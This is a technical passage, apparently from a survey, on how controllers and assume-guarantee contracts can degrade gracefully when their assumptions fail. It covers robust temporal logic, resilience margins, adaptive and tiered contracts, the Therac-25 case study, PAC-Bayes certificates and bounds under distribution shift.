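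The formula □(p ⇒ ◇q) has the value 1111 if a response q follows every request p. At 0111, infinitely many requests still lead to infinitely many responses, which is known as strong fairness. At 0011, only weak fairness holds, meaning that there are infinitely many responses if p holds at every step from some point on. At 0001, the only guarantee is that q holds at least once if p holds at every step.

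Tabuada and Neider verify a formula with n distinct subformulas by building an automaton whose size grows roughly as 5ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ for ordinary LTL. *Being Correct Is Not Enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) reduces the bound to 3ⁿ for a large fragment of the logic. For n = 10, these factors are about 9.8 million for the original construction, 59,000 for the fragment and 1,000 for LTL. In the paper's experiments, verification within the fragment took somewhat longer than for LTL but scaled similarly. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, as it does for LTL.

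The value of "φ and ψ" is the lower of the two values, which causes trouble when a contract mixes safety and liveness. The emergency-braking supervisor assumes that the road is clear infinitely often. Suppose the road is clear only during the first minute, and all the other assumptions hold. The liveness assumption then has the value 0001, and so does the conjunction of all the assumptions. The implication is true as long as every guarantee has at least the value 0001, so the rule "command a stop after an urgent signal" has to hold at only one step. GR(1)'s strict reading would have kept that rule in force. The designer can keep it in force in robust LTL by writing a separate implication from the safety assumptions to the braking rule.

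### Fatal errors and slow recovery

Suppose a sensor misses one urgent signal and the car hits an obstacle. The assumption and the guarantee □¬hit each fail only once, so robust LTL gives both the value 0111, the mildest grade of failure, even if the crash is fatal. The implication from the assumption to the guarantee then has the value 1111, the best possible.

The designer can correct this by adding a variable "wrecked" that becomes true at the crash and stays true. Then ¬wrecked holds at only finitely many steps, so the guarantee □¬wrecked has the value 0001 and the implication is no longer true. With error counting, the designer can treat the crash as infinitely many errors, so that a robust controller may not let it happen after finitely many violations of the assumption. Either specification may be unrealizable if a missed signal can leave the car too close to stop.

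Robust LTL also sets no deadline for recovery. On the trace with one collision, a controller that stopped for a million steps and then resumed would get 1111, the same as P. It would also meet RATSY's requirement on that trace. An error count would show the difference, since this controller would have a million errors and P would have one.

Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2019), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, combine the five values with an operator that means "within k steps". The requirement that two components always synchronize again within k steps has the value 1111 if they do so throughout, and 0111 if they do so from some step onwards. The next two lower values, for infinitely many synchronizations and for at least one, don't depend on k. This logic can express a deadline, but it excludes implication to keep its problems decidable, so a designer can't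 write A ⇒ G in it as a single formula.

### Environments that are better than the worst case

Synthesis for all of these measures normally evaluates a controller by its worst trace. Suppose a designer drops the arbiter's assumption and asks for the highest value of G that a controller can ensure in robust LTL. If the clients collide at every step, G has the value 0000 whatever the controller does. The highest value any controller can ensure is therefore 0000, and a controller that never grants anything ensures it too. Worst-case synthesis can return that controller instead of one that serves well-behaved clients.

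Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, address this with adaptive strategies. An adaptive controller watches for environment moves that raise the value it can ensure, and changes its strategy to secure the higher value. For example, suppose client 1 can log off permanently. Once it does, no more collisions can occur, so the controller can ensure at least 0111 by serving client 0 correctly from then on, and an adaptive controller must do so.

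Good behaviour that the environment could still reverse helps much less. If both clients stay connected but stop colliding, they could start again and collide at every later step. After one correct step, the controller has secured the value 0001 and cannot ensure a higher one. An adaptive controller may then stop granting, even if the clients never collide again. The designer can rule this out by restoring the assumption and requiring the resulting implication to have the value 1111.

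Nayak and colleagues also define strongly adaptive strategies, which steer the run towards positions where the environment has more opportunities to make helpful moves. Such a strategy doesn't always exist, but their algorithm decides whether one does and, if so, computes it. Adaptive and strongly adaptive strategies both take doubly exponential time to compute in the worst case, as does ordinary LTL synthesis.

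### Choosing a definition

The right definition depends mainly on how harm accumulates.

| Kind of harm | Suitable definition | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Errors have comparable costs that add up, as with dropped requests | Error ratio, with the constant d | A cost for each error |
| One user's endless demands deprive others of service | Number of failed liveness properties | A sensible division into properties |
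| Any loss is unacceptable, and violations are few and well spaced | k-resilience | Slack in the system and a bound on each violation |
| The main danger is that the system never recovers | Robust LTL or RATSY's condition | A formula, with permanent damage marked as permanent |

A real system will often need more than one of these. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) combines two for GR(1) specifications. After a temporary violation of safety assumptions, the system must recover with as few errors as possible, and if liveness assumptions fail, it must still fulfil as many guarantees as possible. A designer might require that the car never hits an obstacle despite up to k missed signals, and accept a bounded number of unnecessary stops for each false alarm. The obstacle requirement then needs its own proof, because averaging a crash with the unnecessary stops would hide the crash.

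## Contracts that state what is promised outside the assumption

A designer who can limit the damage from a violated assumption should state that limit in the contract, where the people who rely on the system can find it. Sometimes the designer can prove that the whole guarantee holds under certain deviations from the assumption, which widens the certificate's envelope. For larger deviations, the contract can state a weaker guarantee.

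### Safe environmental envelopes

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, compute how far an environment can depart from its model before a safety property fails. Their model of an environment E is a finite set of states with transitions between them, each labelled with an action. A deviation d is a set of extra transitions, and E_d is the environment with those transitions added. A controller C is robust to d if E_d and C, running together, still satisfy the safety property P:

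E_d ∥ C ⊨ P

They consider only additions, because removing transitions removes runs and can't make a safe system unsafe.

The robustness of C, written Δ, is the set of the largest deviations to which C is robust, meaning those that no other such deviation contains. There can be several, because two additions that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. Suppose a patient may receive at most two doses of a drug. In the model, the environment triggers one dose as it moves from state 1 to state 2, and then stops. Adding a transition from 2 to 3 that triggers a dose is safe, since the total is then two. Adding only a transition from 3 to 2 that triggers a dose is also safe, because the environment never reaches state 3. With both transitions, the environment can move back and forth between 2 and 3, triggering doses without end, so no member of Δ can contain both.

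Checking every deviation separately is impractical. An environment with 5 states and 4 actions has 100 possible transitions, and the number of sets of transitions grows exponentially with that number. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead add all the transitions at once and use controller synthesis to find which ones to remove. Their method is still exponential in the worst case, but it scaled better than brute-force search in their experiments. A designer can also exclude deviations that are physically impossible.

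Their main case study compares two radiation therapy machines. The Therac-25 gave several patients fatal overdoses, while its predecessor, the Therac-20, had no such reputation. In the model, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for an electron beam, presses Enter, waits for a "beam ready" message and types "b" to fire. The safety property requires a part called the flattener to be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray. Both machines satisfy it if the nurse follows this procedure, so ordinary verification finds no difference between them.

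The Therac-20 is more robust than the Therac-25. If a nurse selects the electron beam, presses the up arrow to go back, changes to X-rays and fires quickly, the Therac-25 can deliver the X-ray before the flattener has rotated into place. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that prevented this, but its makers left them out of the Therac-25 because of their cost. When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the modelled software to ignore the keyboard until the rotation was complete, the Therac-25 became exactly as robust as the Therac-20. They already knew about the accidents, so the study doesn't prove that the method would have prevented them. But nobody had to give the tool the fatal sequence of keys, only a model that included the up arrow.

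The two-client arbiter's envelope cannot be wider than its assumption, because that assumption is already the weakest that allows immediate grants. A wider envelope requires some slack in the system, which the Therac-20 had because of its interlocks.

### The largest disturbance a controller can withstand

For systems with numerical states, such as positions and speeds, the size of the envelope can be a single number. Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, study systems of the form

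x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + d(k)

where x is the state, u the control input and d a disturbance. The resilience of the system is the largest ε such that some controller from a chosen family satisfies the specification for all disturbances whose components stay between −ε and ε. The specification covers a fixed number of steps.

One of their examples is a mobile robot that must be in one region at step 2, stay in another from step 4 to step 6, and never leave a larger area. With a linear controller, its resilience is 0.0686, while the regions are about 0.6 across. In simulations, the robot met its specification in all 100 runs with disturbances below 0.0686, but missed the first region in a run with a larger disturbance.

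The limit depends on the chosen family of controllers, because the robot had to use the same linear rule at every step. Its next position is its current position plus the input and the disturbance, and the example puts no limit on the input. A controller with a different target for each step could therefore aim at the centre of the required region and miss only by the latest disturbance. It would withstand disturbances of up to 0.275, which is half the height of the second region and about four times the published figure.

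For nonlinear systems, Ait Si and colleagues estimate resilience from random samples of disturbances. In a cruise-control example, 500 samples gave a resilience of 0.0305. With 99% confidence, a new random disturbance of that size has less than a 4.6% chance of breaking the specification. With 10 samples, the resilience appears higher, at 0.039, but the bound on the chance of failure rises to 85%. These bounds apply to randomly drawn disturbances, and an adversary could choose worse ones.

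A controller may also need more force than the brakes or motors can supply. Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore add a limit on the input. They also define the reverse measure, "effort", as the smallest input limit that suffices for a given disturbance. A designer can weight resilience and effort and compute the best compromise.

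Designers may already have a controller they want to keep. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) start from a controller that an algorithm synthesized on a finite grid of states, and compute how large a disturbance it can withstand without being modified. If every possible next state lies well inside the set where the controller needs it to be, the distance to the edge of that set is a margin for disturbances. Their method covers runs of unlimited length and four kinds of specification: staying in a set, reaching it, eventually staying in it forever, and visiting it infinitely often.

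In all this work, the guarantee applies in full up to the limit and not at all beyond it. A certificate with a limit of 0.0686 does not cover a disturbance of 0.07, just as k-resilience does not cover violation k + 1.

### Adaptive contracts

A contract can instead let the guarantee weaken gradually. In *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation*, Kang, Ganlath and colleagues define an adaptive contract as a triple (A, G, ω), where ω maps the size of a violation of the assumption to the largest permitted loss of the guarantee. The full guarantee must hold where ω is 0, and the system may do anything where ω is infinite. In an ordinary contract, ω is infinite for every violation. A contract with a resilience limit has ω = 0 up to the limit and ω = ∞ above it.

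To measure violations and losses, Kang and colleagues use signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to real-valued signals. It gives each formula a robustness ρ, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if the signal violates it. For "the time to collision is at least 3 seconds", ρ is the time to collision minus 3, so a value of 1 second gives −2. The robustness of a longer formula comes from its parts:

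- For "φ and ψ", it is the lower of the two values.
- For □φ, it is the lowest value that φ has over time.
- For ◇φ, it is the highest value that φ has over time.

If v is the size of the violation, the contract requires that

0 ≤ −ρ(A) ≤ v implies −ρ(G) ≤ ω(v)

Their main example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and receives data about it over a network:

A = □(delay ≤ 100 ms)

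G = □(time to collision ≥ 3 s) ∧ □◇(gap ≤ 20 m)

The first part of the guarantee is for safety. The second helps traffic flow by requiring the gap to keep returning to 20 metres or less.

Suppose the delay rises to 500 ms, which is 400 ms over the assumed limit. The car is now acting on older information, so it should stay further back. In the example, the system computes a permitted loss of 2, which relaxes the limit on the gap to 22 metres. It searches for the smallest loss that satisfies its constraints, together with a series of accelerations that achieves it. To be cautious, it assumes that the car in front braked as hard as possible during the extra delay. If maximum braking is 8 m/s², this reduces the estimated gap by 0.64 metres over the extra 0.4 seconds. When the delay falls below 100 ms again, the system restores the original guarantee.

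### One number for two promises

A contract with a single robustness number can't relax the gap limit without also relaxing the collision limit. The robustness of G is the lower of two values: one is the time to collision minus 3, and the other is 20 minus the gap. (The □ and ◇ operators take the worst and best of these over time.) A permitted loss of 2 therefore allows both values to fall to −2. This permits a car with a gap of 22 metres and a time to collision of 3 seconds, but also one with a gap of 15 metres and a time to collision of 1 second. With a permitted loss of 3, the time to collision could fall to zero.

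The problem comes from comparing seconds with metres. If the designer measured time in milliseconds, a loss of 2 would allow the time to collision to fall only to 2.998 seconds. So how well the contract protects people in the car depends on the choice of unit. Whatever the unit, any loss that relaxes the gap also permits some shortfall in the time to collision.

Kang and colleagues avoid this in practice by adding a separate constraint when they compute ω. The estimated time to collision, allowing for the extra delay, must be at least 3 seconds. Stating this limit in the contract would be safer, and could be done by giving each part of the guarantee its own ω. The ω for time to collision would be 0 up to some maximum delay, while the ω for the gap would grow with the delay. Designers of other components could then rely on the collision limit without knowing how the optimizer works.

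Kang and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator. The car in front drove along a 244-metre path with a target speed of 35 m/s, and the researchers delayed the following car's distance sensor by 3, 7, 10 or 12 samples. They ran each case once with adaptation and once without. For simplicity, the safety requirement was a gap of at least 5 metres instead of a time to collision. Without adaptation, the following car collided in one of the runs with delays of 7 and 10 samples and nearly collided in the other. With adaptation it avoided both, although its performance still got worse as the delay grew.

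There was only one run per condition, so this shows that the method can work but not how often it does. The optimizer failed to find a solution more often at longer delays, and when it failed, the car went back to its original target gap, as if there were no delay. The adaptation was therefore least dependable at longer delays, where it was most needed, and a certificate would have to cover those failures too. A simple remedy might be to keep the last gap that worked, or a larger one, until the optimizer succeeds again.

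### Input-to-state stability

Kang and colleagues say that stability in control theory partly inspired ω. The closest counterpart is input-to-state stability, which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has this property if its state always satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup over s ≤ t of |d(s)|)

Here |x(t)| is the distance from the desired state and d is the disturbance. The function β gives the effect of starting away from the desired state, which fades to zero over time. The function γ gives the lasting effect of the largest disturbance so far. It is zero when there has been no disturbance and increases with the disturbance's size.

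Consider a car whose error in following distance halves at each step, apart from a new disturbance:

x(k+1) = ½x(k) + d(k)

The effects of past disturbances shrink by half at each step, so together they never exceed twice the largest one. This gives the bound

|x(k)| ≤ |x(0)|/2ᵏ + 2·max|d|

If the car starts with an error of 8 metres and no disturbance exceeds 1 metre, the error after five steps is at most 0.25 + 2 = 2.25 metres.

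The function γ plays the same role as ω, but input-to-state stability requires the loss to be finite for disturbances of every size, whereas ω may be infinite. The bound also covers recovery after the disturbances stop. The designer can then treat the current state as a new starting point, and β shows how quickly the error disappears. An adaptive contract has no recovery term unless the designer adds one.

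A system with limited actuators often can't satisfy this stronger requirement. Suppose the error doubles at each step and the controller can correct it by at most 1:

x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + d(k), with |u(k)| ≤ 1

If the error is 0 and a single disturbance pushes it to 1.5, even the best corrections leave it at 2, then 3, then 5, and it never returns to 0, even without another disturbance. The designer can then prove a bound only for small disturbances. A finite bound also does not always mean safety, because an error of 2 metres may be harmless on an open road and fatal beside a cliff. The error ratio for discrete systems is similar to input-to-state stability with a linear γ, except that it counts mistakes instead of measuring distances.

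### Tiers of assumptions and goals

Some violations of an assumption can't usefully be measured by size. A storage shelf, for example, either jams or works. A designer may then prefer to list a few levels of service with the conditions for each. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) does this with a stack of environment models, using the example of a warehouse where robots collect products for customers' orders.

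| Tier | Goal | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep delivering complete orders | Every product is eventually in stock, all storage slots work, and the robot moves reliably |
| 2 | Keep delivering orders with at least one product in stock | One product is eventually in stock, one slot works, and the robot moves reliably |
| 1 | Move supplied products into storage | The robot moves reliably between the supply area and storage |
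| 0 | None | None |

The system uses the highest tier whose model fits what has happened so far. If a storage slot jams, the system may have to drop from tier 3 to tier 2. A lower tier's model must allow all the behaviour that the models above it allow. A higher tier's controller may take only actions that the controllers below it would also allow. Otherwise, the system could drop to a lower tier in a situation that the lower controller was not built to handle. For example, if the tier 1 strategy depends on keeping an aisle clear, the tier 3 controller must not fill that aisle with half-finished orders.

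Under these conditions, D'Ippolito and colleagues state a theorem about graceful degradation. If the environment stays within the model for tier i, the system satisfies the goals of tier i and all lower tiers. The theorem assumes that the software always reacts before the environment moves again, and it requires a way to detect a mismatch between the model and events. In one of their simulations, a robot that couldn't sense its location tried twice to move east but stayed where it was both times. The system dropped out of tier 3 only when the robot then failed to pick up a product that should have been there.

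A system can also return to a higher tier by computing a new controller for it. In the same example, a new tier 3 controller could first try to put something down, because the result would help determine where the robot was. The restored guarantee applies only from that point on.

Safety goals, such as "never pick up a second product", suit the lower tiers better than liveness goals, such as "keep delivering orders". For a safety goal, synthesis can produce a controller that allows every safe strategy, which leaves the higher tiers free to choose among them. This is not always possible for a liveness goal. The lower controller may commit to a strategy that makes the higher goal impossible, even though another strategy would have achieved both.

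### Contracts that change during a run

Strong and weak contracts, a format for reusable software components, also pair several assumptions with several guarantees. The strong assumption must hold wherever a designer uses the component, and if it fails, the component guarantees nothing. Each weak contract adds a guarantee for environments that satisfy a further assumption.

Phan-Minh and Murray (2019), in *Contracts of Reactivity*, show what happens when a designer combines ordinary contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) so that a system must meet both. The result is

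(A₁ ∨ A₂, (A₁ → G₁) ∧ (A₂ → G₂))

Each implication applies to the run as a whole. If A₁ holds for a thousand steps and then fails, the combined contract does not guarantee G₁ even for those thousand steps, although a controller that can't predict the failure will normally have satisfied G₁ until then.

Phan-Minh and Murray illustrate their objection with a car park where robot valets fetch cars. The contract assumes that each valet works at a certain speed and guarantees a maximum waiting time. If one car runs out of fuel and delays its valet, the assumption is false, and all the other valets may stop work without breaking the contract. A designer could avoid this by assuming that valets are slow, but the guaranteed maximum wait would then be longer for every customer, just to allow for one unusual delay.

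Their alternative, a reactive contract, has four parts:

- a set of assumptions
- a set of guarantees
- a list of contingencies, meaning sequences in which one assumption may replace another during a run
- a list of reactions, which pair the assumptions in each sequence with guarantees

The system must satisfy the guarantee for the current assumption and switch to the next guarantee as soon as the assumption changes. So that the system can detect the change, no two assumptions in the set may allow the same first step. If the environment's behaviour does not match any assumption in the set, the contract again guarantees nothing.

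### A two-tier certificate for the arbiter

The two-client arbiter can have a useful lower tier. Until the clients first request together, it grants every request at once. After that, it grants every request within two steps, counting the step in which the request arrives. The upper tier needs the original assumption, but the lower tier needs no assumption about the requests because it is the relaxed guarantee that an alternating arbiter meets in every environment.

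To write this as a formula, let c mean that both clients request, I that every request gets an immediate grant, and L that every request gets a grant now or at the next step:

c = r₀ ∧ r₁

I = (r₀ → g₀) ∧ (r₁ → g₁)

L = (r₀ → (g₀ ∨ ○g₀)) ∧ (r₁ → (g₁ ∨ ○g₁))

The certificate is then

□¬(g₀ ∧ g₁) ∧ (I W c) ∧ □(c → □L)

The arbiter never grants both clients at the same time. I holds until a coincidence occurs, or forever if none does. L always holds from a coincidence onwards.

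A simple controller satisfies this for every sequence of requests. It copies requests to grants until both clients first make a request at the same step. At that step it grants client 0, then alternates between the clients regardless of what they request. No earlier request is still waiting when the alternation begins, because the controller granted each one immediately.

| Step | Requests | Grant | Requests answered |
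|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₀ | g₀ | Client 0, at once |
| 2 | r₀ and r₁ | g₀ | Client 0, at once |
| 3 | r₁ | g₁ | Client 1, from steps 2 and 3 |
| 4 | r₁ | g₀ | None |
| 5 | none | g₁ | Client 1, from step 4 |

This can also be written as a reactive contract. The first assumption is that no coincidence occurs, and the second is that one occurs now and anything may follow. The two assumptions always differ at the first step, so the arbiter can determine which one applies.

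The delay at step 4 is unnecessary, since nobody else was waiting. A better controller would serve a waiting client if there is one and otherwise copy the requests. It satisfies the same certificate and would answer the request at step 4 immediately. But even this controller may never return to immediate service. Suppose that after simultaneous requests at step 2, client 0 requests alone at step 3, client 1 at step 4, and so on in turn. At each step the controller is still answering the previous request, so every later grant comes one step late, even though the clients never request simultaneously again.

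A permanent delay of one step scores badly on the error-counting measure, because one violation leads to infinitely many errors against the original guarantee. A controller that drops client 1's request in a collision makes only one error. Which is better depends on the clients. If a lost request means a lost payment, the delay is much better, but if late data is useless, it is better to drop the request and recover at once.

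The lower tier also depends on what counts as an answer. In the table, the grant at step 3 answers two requests from client 1. If each request needed its own grant and two clients both made requests at every step, the arbiter could grant only one of the two new requests per step. Waiting times would grow without limit, so no controller could guarantee a deadline without an assumption about the number of requests.

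### Deviations that nobody described

All these contracts need someone to describe the deviation in advance. The envelopes of Meira-Góes and colleagues add transitions between the model's existing states, using its existing actions. If their Therac model had omitted the up arrow, Δ could not have revealed the fatal sequence. The models in D'Ippolito and colleagues' tiers must all share one set of actions, and Phan-Minh and Murray require a list of contingencies. An open-ended environment may produce something that fits none of these descriptions.

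A function such as ω also depends on a measurement of the violation. In the cruise-control example, a faulty sensor might promptly report that the car in front is 30 metres away when it is only 10 metres away. The delay is below 100 ms, so the measured violation is zero and the system doesn't adapt, even though the real time to collision may be far below 3 seconds. The designer can add sensor accuracy to the assumption, but the car would then need an independent way to check the sensor during the drive. This is the vocabulary problem again, and a more generous ω does not help when v doesn't measure the deviation.

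A tier that assumes nothing about the environment covers every sequence of inputs, so there is no need to list deviations. Its guarantee is usually modest, because it must depend only on what the system itself controls. D'Ippolito and colleagues' tier 0 guarantees nothing. A cruise controller's contract could guarantee that it never commands more than a certain acceleration, but not that it avoids every collision, because another driver may swerve into the car's path.

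The arbiter's lower tier is unusually strong because the arbiter fully controls the grants and one grant can answer any number of requests from the same client. But "no assumption" means only that nothing is assumed about the requests. The chip must still work, and the certificate can't account for a client that bypasses the arbiter.

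## Guarantees over a distribution of environments

A designer who can't describe every environment in advance may still be able to collect examples. If the examples and the environments met after deployment are independent draws from one distribution D, the designer can use the examples to put a statistical bound on the average failure rate over D without describing D. The contract's assumption is then "each environment is an independent draw from D", and its guarantee is "the average failure rate is at most q". An open-ended environment can't satisfy this assumption forever, so the certificate is much more useful if the designer can also work out how much the guarantee weakens when the distribution shifts away from D.

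### PAC-Bayes control

The worked case here is a method from robotics that dates from 2018. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, give the extended version. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) An environment can be anything external to the robot, such as a field of obstacles, a gust of wind or an object to grasp. The method has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies, before seeing any environments.
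2. The designer samples N training environments from D and computes what each policy would cost in each of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. This usually requires a simulator.
3. An algorithm chooses a second distribution over policies, P, that makes the bound below as small as possible.
4. The deployed robot draws its policy from P.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

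C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

C_S(P) is the average cost on the training environments, and C_D(P) is the average cost over D. If a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, C_D(P) is the average failure rate. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far P has moved from P₀. This term penalizes fitting the policy too closely to the training environments.

In the main experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to drive among 20 to 40 cylinders without hitting any. The algorithm chose among 50 simple steering rules, with a uniform prior and δ = 0.01. Majumdar and his coauthors then estimated the true failure rate on 100,000 fresh environments.

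| Training environments | Certified failure rate | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

With only 100 environments, the certified success rate was 82.2%, while the true rate was about 91.3%. Most of the gap comes from the small sample. At N = 100 the square-root term is at least 0.19, even if P never moves from P₀, and at N = 10,000 it is between 0.02 and 0.03. (The certified figures come from a somewhat tighter version of the formula.)

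The certificate covers only the distribution from which the environments were sampled. Majumdar and colleagues also trained a policy for a small drone on 1,000 simulated environments and certified a success rate of 88.6%, but only in the simulator. The real drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is encouraging, though this result is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats real environments as the distribution of interest and uses simulation only to help narrow the confidence interval.

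### How many environments are bad

A failure rate of 5% could mean that the robot fails one time in 20 in every environment, or that it always fails in one environment in 20. PAC-Bayes control doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the certificate in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) does. The user picks a performance level B, and the certificate bounds the share of tasks on which the policy's average performance reaches B. The policy can come from any training method.

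The method samples tasks from the unknown distribution, runs the policy many times on each, and computes a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance for each task. The certificate depends on how many of these bounds fall below the threshold B, with a correction for the chance that some of the bounds are wrong. In tests on a grid world, two simulated walking and running robots, and a navigation task, the certified share was always below the share estimated from 10 million runs.

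A finite sample still weakens the guarantee noticeably. The grid-world experiment used 200 tasks, 1,000 runs per task and 99% confidence. Even if the policy's lower bound exceeded B on all 200 tasks, the formula would certify only that the policy reaches B on about 93% of tasks in the distribution.

Both methods need independent samples. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, relax this requirement to allow data in which each state depends on the one before, and still obtain informative certificates for a modern learning algorithm. A generator that chooses tasks in response to the policy also breaks independence, because the tasks then depend on the policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses a version of this problem. An error threshold calibrated under one policy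 isn't valid for the next, so the method adds an offset that bounds the effect of the policy change.

### Total variation distance

Suppose the deployed system meets environments from a new distribution D′. The total variation distance between D and D′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of environments:

TV(D, D′) = max over sets A of |D′(A) − D(A)|

The environments in which the system fails are one such set. So

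failure rate under D′ ≤ failure rate under D + TV(D, D′)

This is the simplest degradation law for a statistical certificate, and it holds for any system. In the terms of an adaptive contract, the size of the violation, v, is the total variation distance, and ω(v) = v. *PACT* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, uses the same property of total variation to limit how sharply a policy can change between training stages.

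For example, a delivery robot has a certified failure rate of 5%. After a change in its territory, 10% of its tasks are of an entirely new kind, and the rest arrive with the same relative frequencies as before. At worst, the robot fails every new task, so its failure rate is at most

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

The total variation distance is 0.1, so the general law gives 5% + 10% = 15%. The half-point difference arises because the general law doesn't use the information about the remaining tasks. It allows for the case where the new tasks replaced only tasks that the robot used to complete, so that all the old failures would remain and 15% would be correct.

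| Share of new tasks | Direct calculation | General law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 6% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 95% |

The law can't be improved without more information about the shift. In the earlier case, an agent fails on one level in a thousand, and a generator uses those levels half the time. The probability of the failing levels rises from 0.001 to 0.5, and if the other levels keep their relative frequencies, the total variation distance is 0.499. The law then gives a failure rate of 0.1% + 49.9% = 50%, which is the agent's actual failure rate.

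The distance also depends on the unit that the certificate covers. If the robot's certificate covers whole days of 20 tasks, such as "on 95% of days, at most three deliveries fail", the relevant distributions are over days. With 10% of tasks new, about 88% of days contain at least one new task, so the distance between the two distributions of days is about 0.88. Under the law, the certificate then guarantees almost nothing. A designer who expects shifts should therefore certify single tasks where possible.

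### Certificates with a stated radius

The designer can build an allowance for shift into the certificate from the start. Majumdar and colleagues do this with a radius in Kullback-Leibler divergence, this time between distributions of environments:

KL(D′‖D) = Σ D′(E) ln(D′(E)/D(E))

The sum runs over environments E, and becomes an integral if they vary continuously. The certificate then holds for every D′ whose divergence from D is at most the radius. The calculation has two stages. The first bounds the failure rate under D by some number c, as before. The second finds the largest c′ that satisfies

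c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ radius

In the experiment, the certificate covered every distribution within a radius of 0.0819. All the obstacles in an environment had the same size, between 0.10 and 1.10 metres in radius. Training favoured small obstacles, while the test distribution made every size equally likely, which raised the average obstacle radius by 0.11 metres and made the environments harder to drive through. With 5,000 training environments, the certified success rate was 80.3% and the estimated true rate under the test distribution was about 91.8%. The certified rate is much lower partly because it has to hold for every distribution within the 0.0819 radius, including one that concentrates on the environments where the robot collides.

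For the delivery robot, with c = 5%, the same radius gives a c′ of about 16%. If the designer knew only that the divergence was at most 0.0819, total variation would give a weaker bound. A standard inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence, about 0.20 here, so the bound on the failure rate would be 25%.

### Why the radius excludes new tasks

A radius in Kullback-Leibler divergence can't cover a task that had probability zero under D. If D(E) = 0 and D′(E) > 0, the ratio D′(E)/D(E) is infinite, and so is the divergence. Even a new task with a probability of one in a million puts D′ outside every finite radius, although it changes the total variation distance by only 0.000001 and the worst possible failure rate by about as little. In the obstacle experiment, this happens if D′ gives any positive probability to an obstacle size above 1.10 metres.

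Giving unexpected situations a tiny probability in advance keeps the Kullback-Leibler divergence finite, but the guarantee can still be weak. Suppose D gave the delivery robot's new tasks a probability of one in a million, and they now make up 10% of all tasks. The divergence is about 1.06, and a certificate with that radius allows a failure rate of 57%, compared with 15% under total variation. Kullback-Leibler divergence therefore suits shifts in the frequency of familiar situations, such as more rain or larger obstacles within the old range, while total variation suits a small share of completely new situations.

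Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, takes account of how different the new situations are. It is the smallest average distance by which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a few obstacles have a radius of 1.11 metres instead of 1.10, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is less than 0.01 metres. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use it to certify controllers for linear systems. If the distance is at most ρ,

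average loss under D′ ≤ average loss under D + Lρ

where L limits how quickly the loss can change as the disturbances change. L depends on the controller, so an algorithm that minimizes the bound will prefer controllers that are less sensitive. Herceg and Antunes criticize the earlier method for adding a penalty that is the same for every policy. That is true of its simpler formula. In the two-stage calculation the penalty does vary, but only with the failure rate under D, so two policies with the same failure rate get the same penalty even if one is far more fragile.

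The numerical example shifts the average disturbance by an amount within a radius of 0.08. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low at every sample size, while the robust bound held. Because the shift was chosen to stay inside the radius, the example confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether real shifts would be that small.

The Wasserstein bound also needs a loss that changes smoothly. A loss of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise can jump when an obstacle moves by a millimetre, so no finite L exists. Someone also has to define the distance between environments. A slightly larger cylinder is close to the old ones, but a list of cylinder sizes doesn't determine how far a moving wall is from them, so the vocabulary problem limits this certificate too.

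### A detector that counts failures

A stated radius is little help if D′ moves outside it unnoticed. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses the certificate to test whether the environments still come from D. If the robot fails more often than its certificate allows, by a margin that chance can't easily explain, they probably don't.

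They first train a policy with a PAC-Bayes bound on its average cost. The bound has to apply to one particular policy, because a deployed robot can't run hundreds of policies in the same environment to compute an average. After n trials in new environments, let τ be the amount by which the average cost exceeds the certified bound. The probability of a result at least this bad without a harmful shift is then at most

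exp(−2nτ²)

as long as the certificate was valid in the first place. If this falls below a chosen level, such as 5%, the detector reports a shift. With a certified failure rate of 10%, the number of trials needed depends heavily on how bad things have become:

| Observed failure rate | Trials before the detector reports a shift |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 150 |

So a complete breakdown shows up almost at once, but a doubling of the failure rate takes 150 trials and 30 failures to establish.

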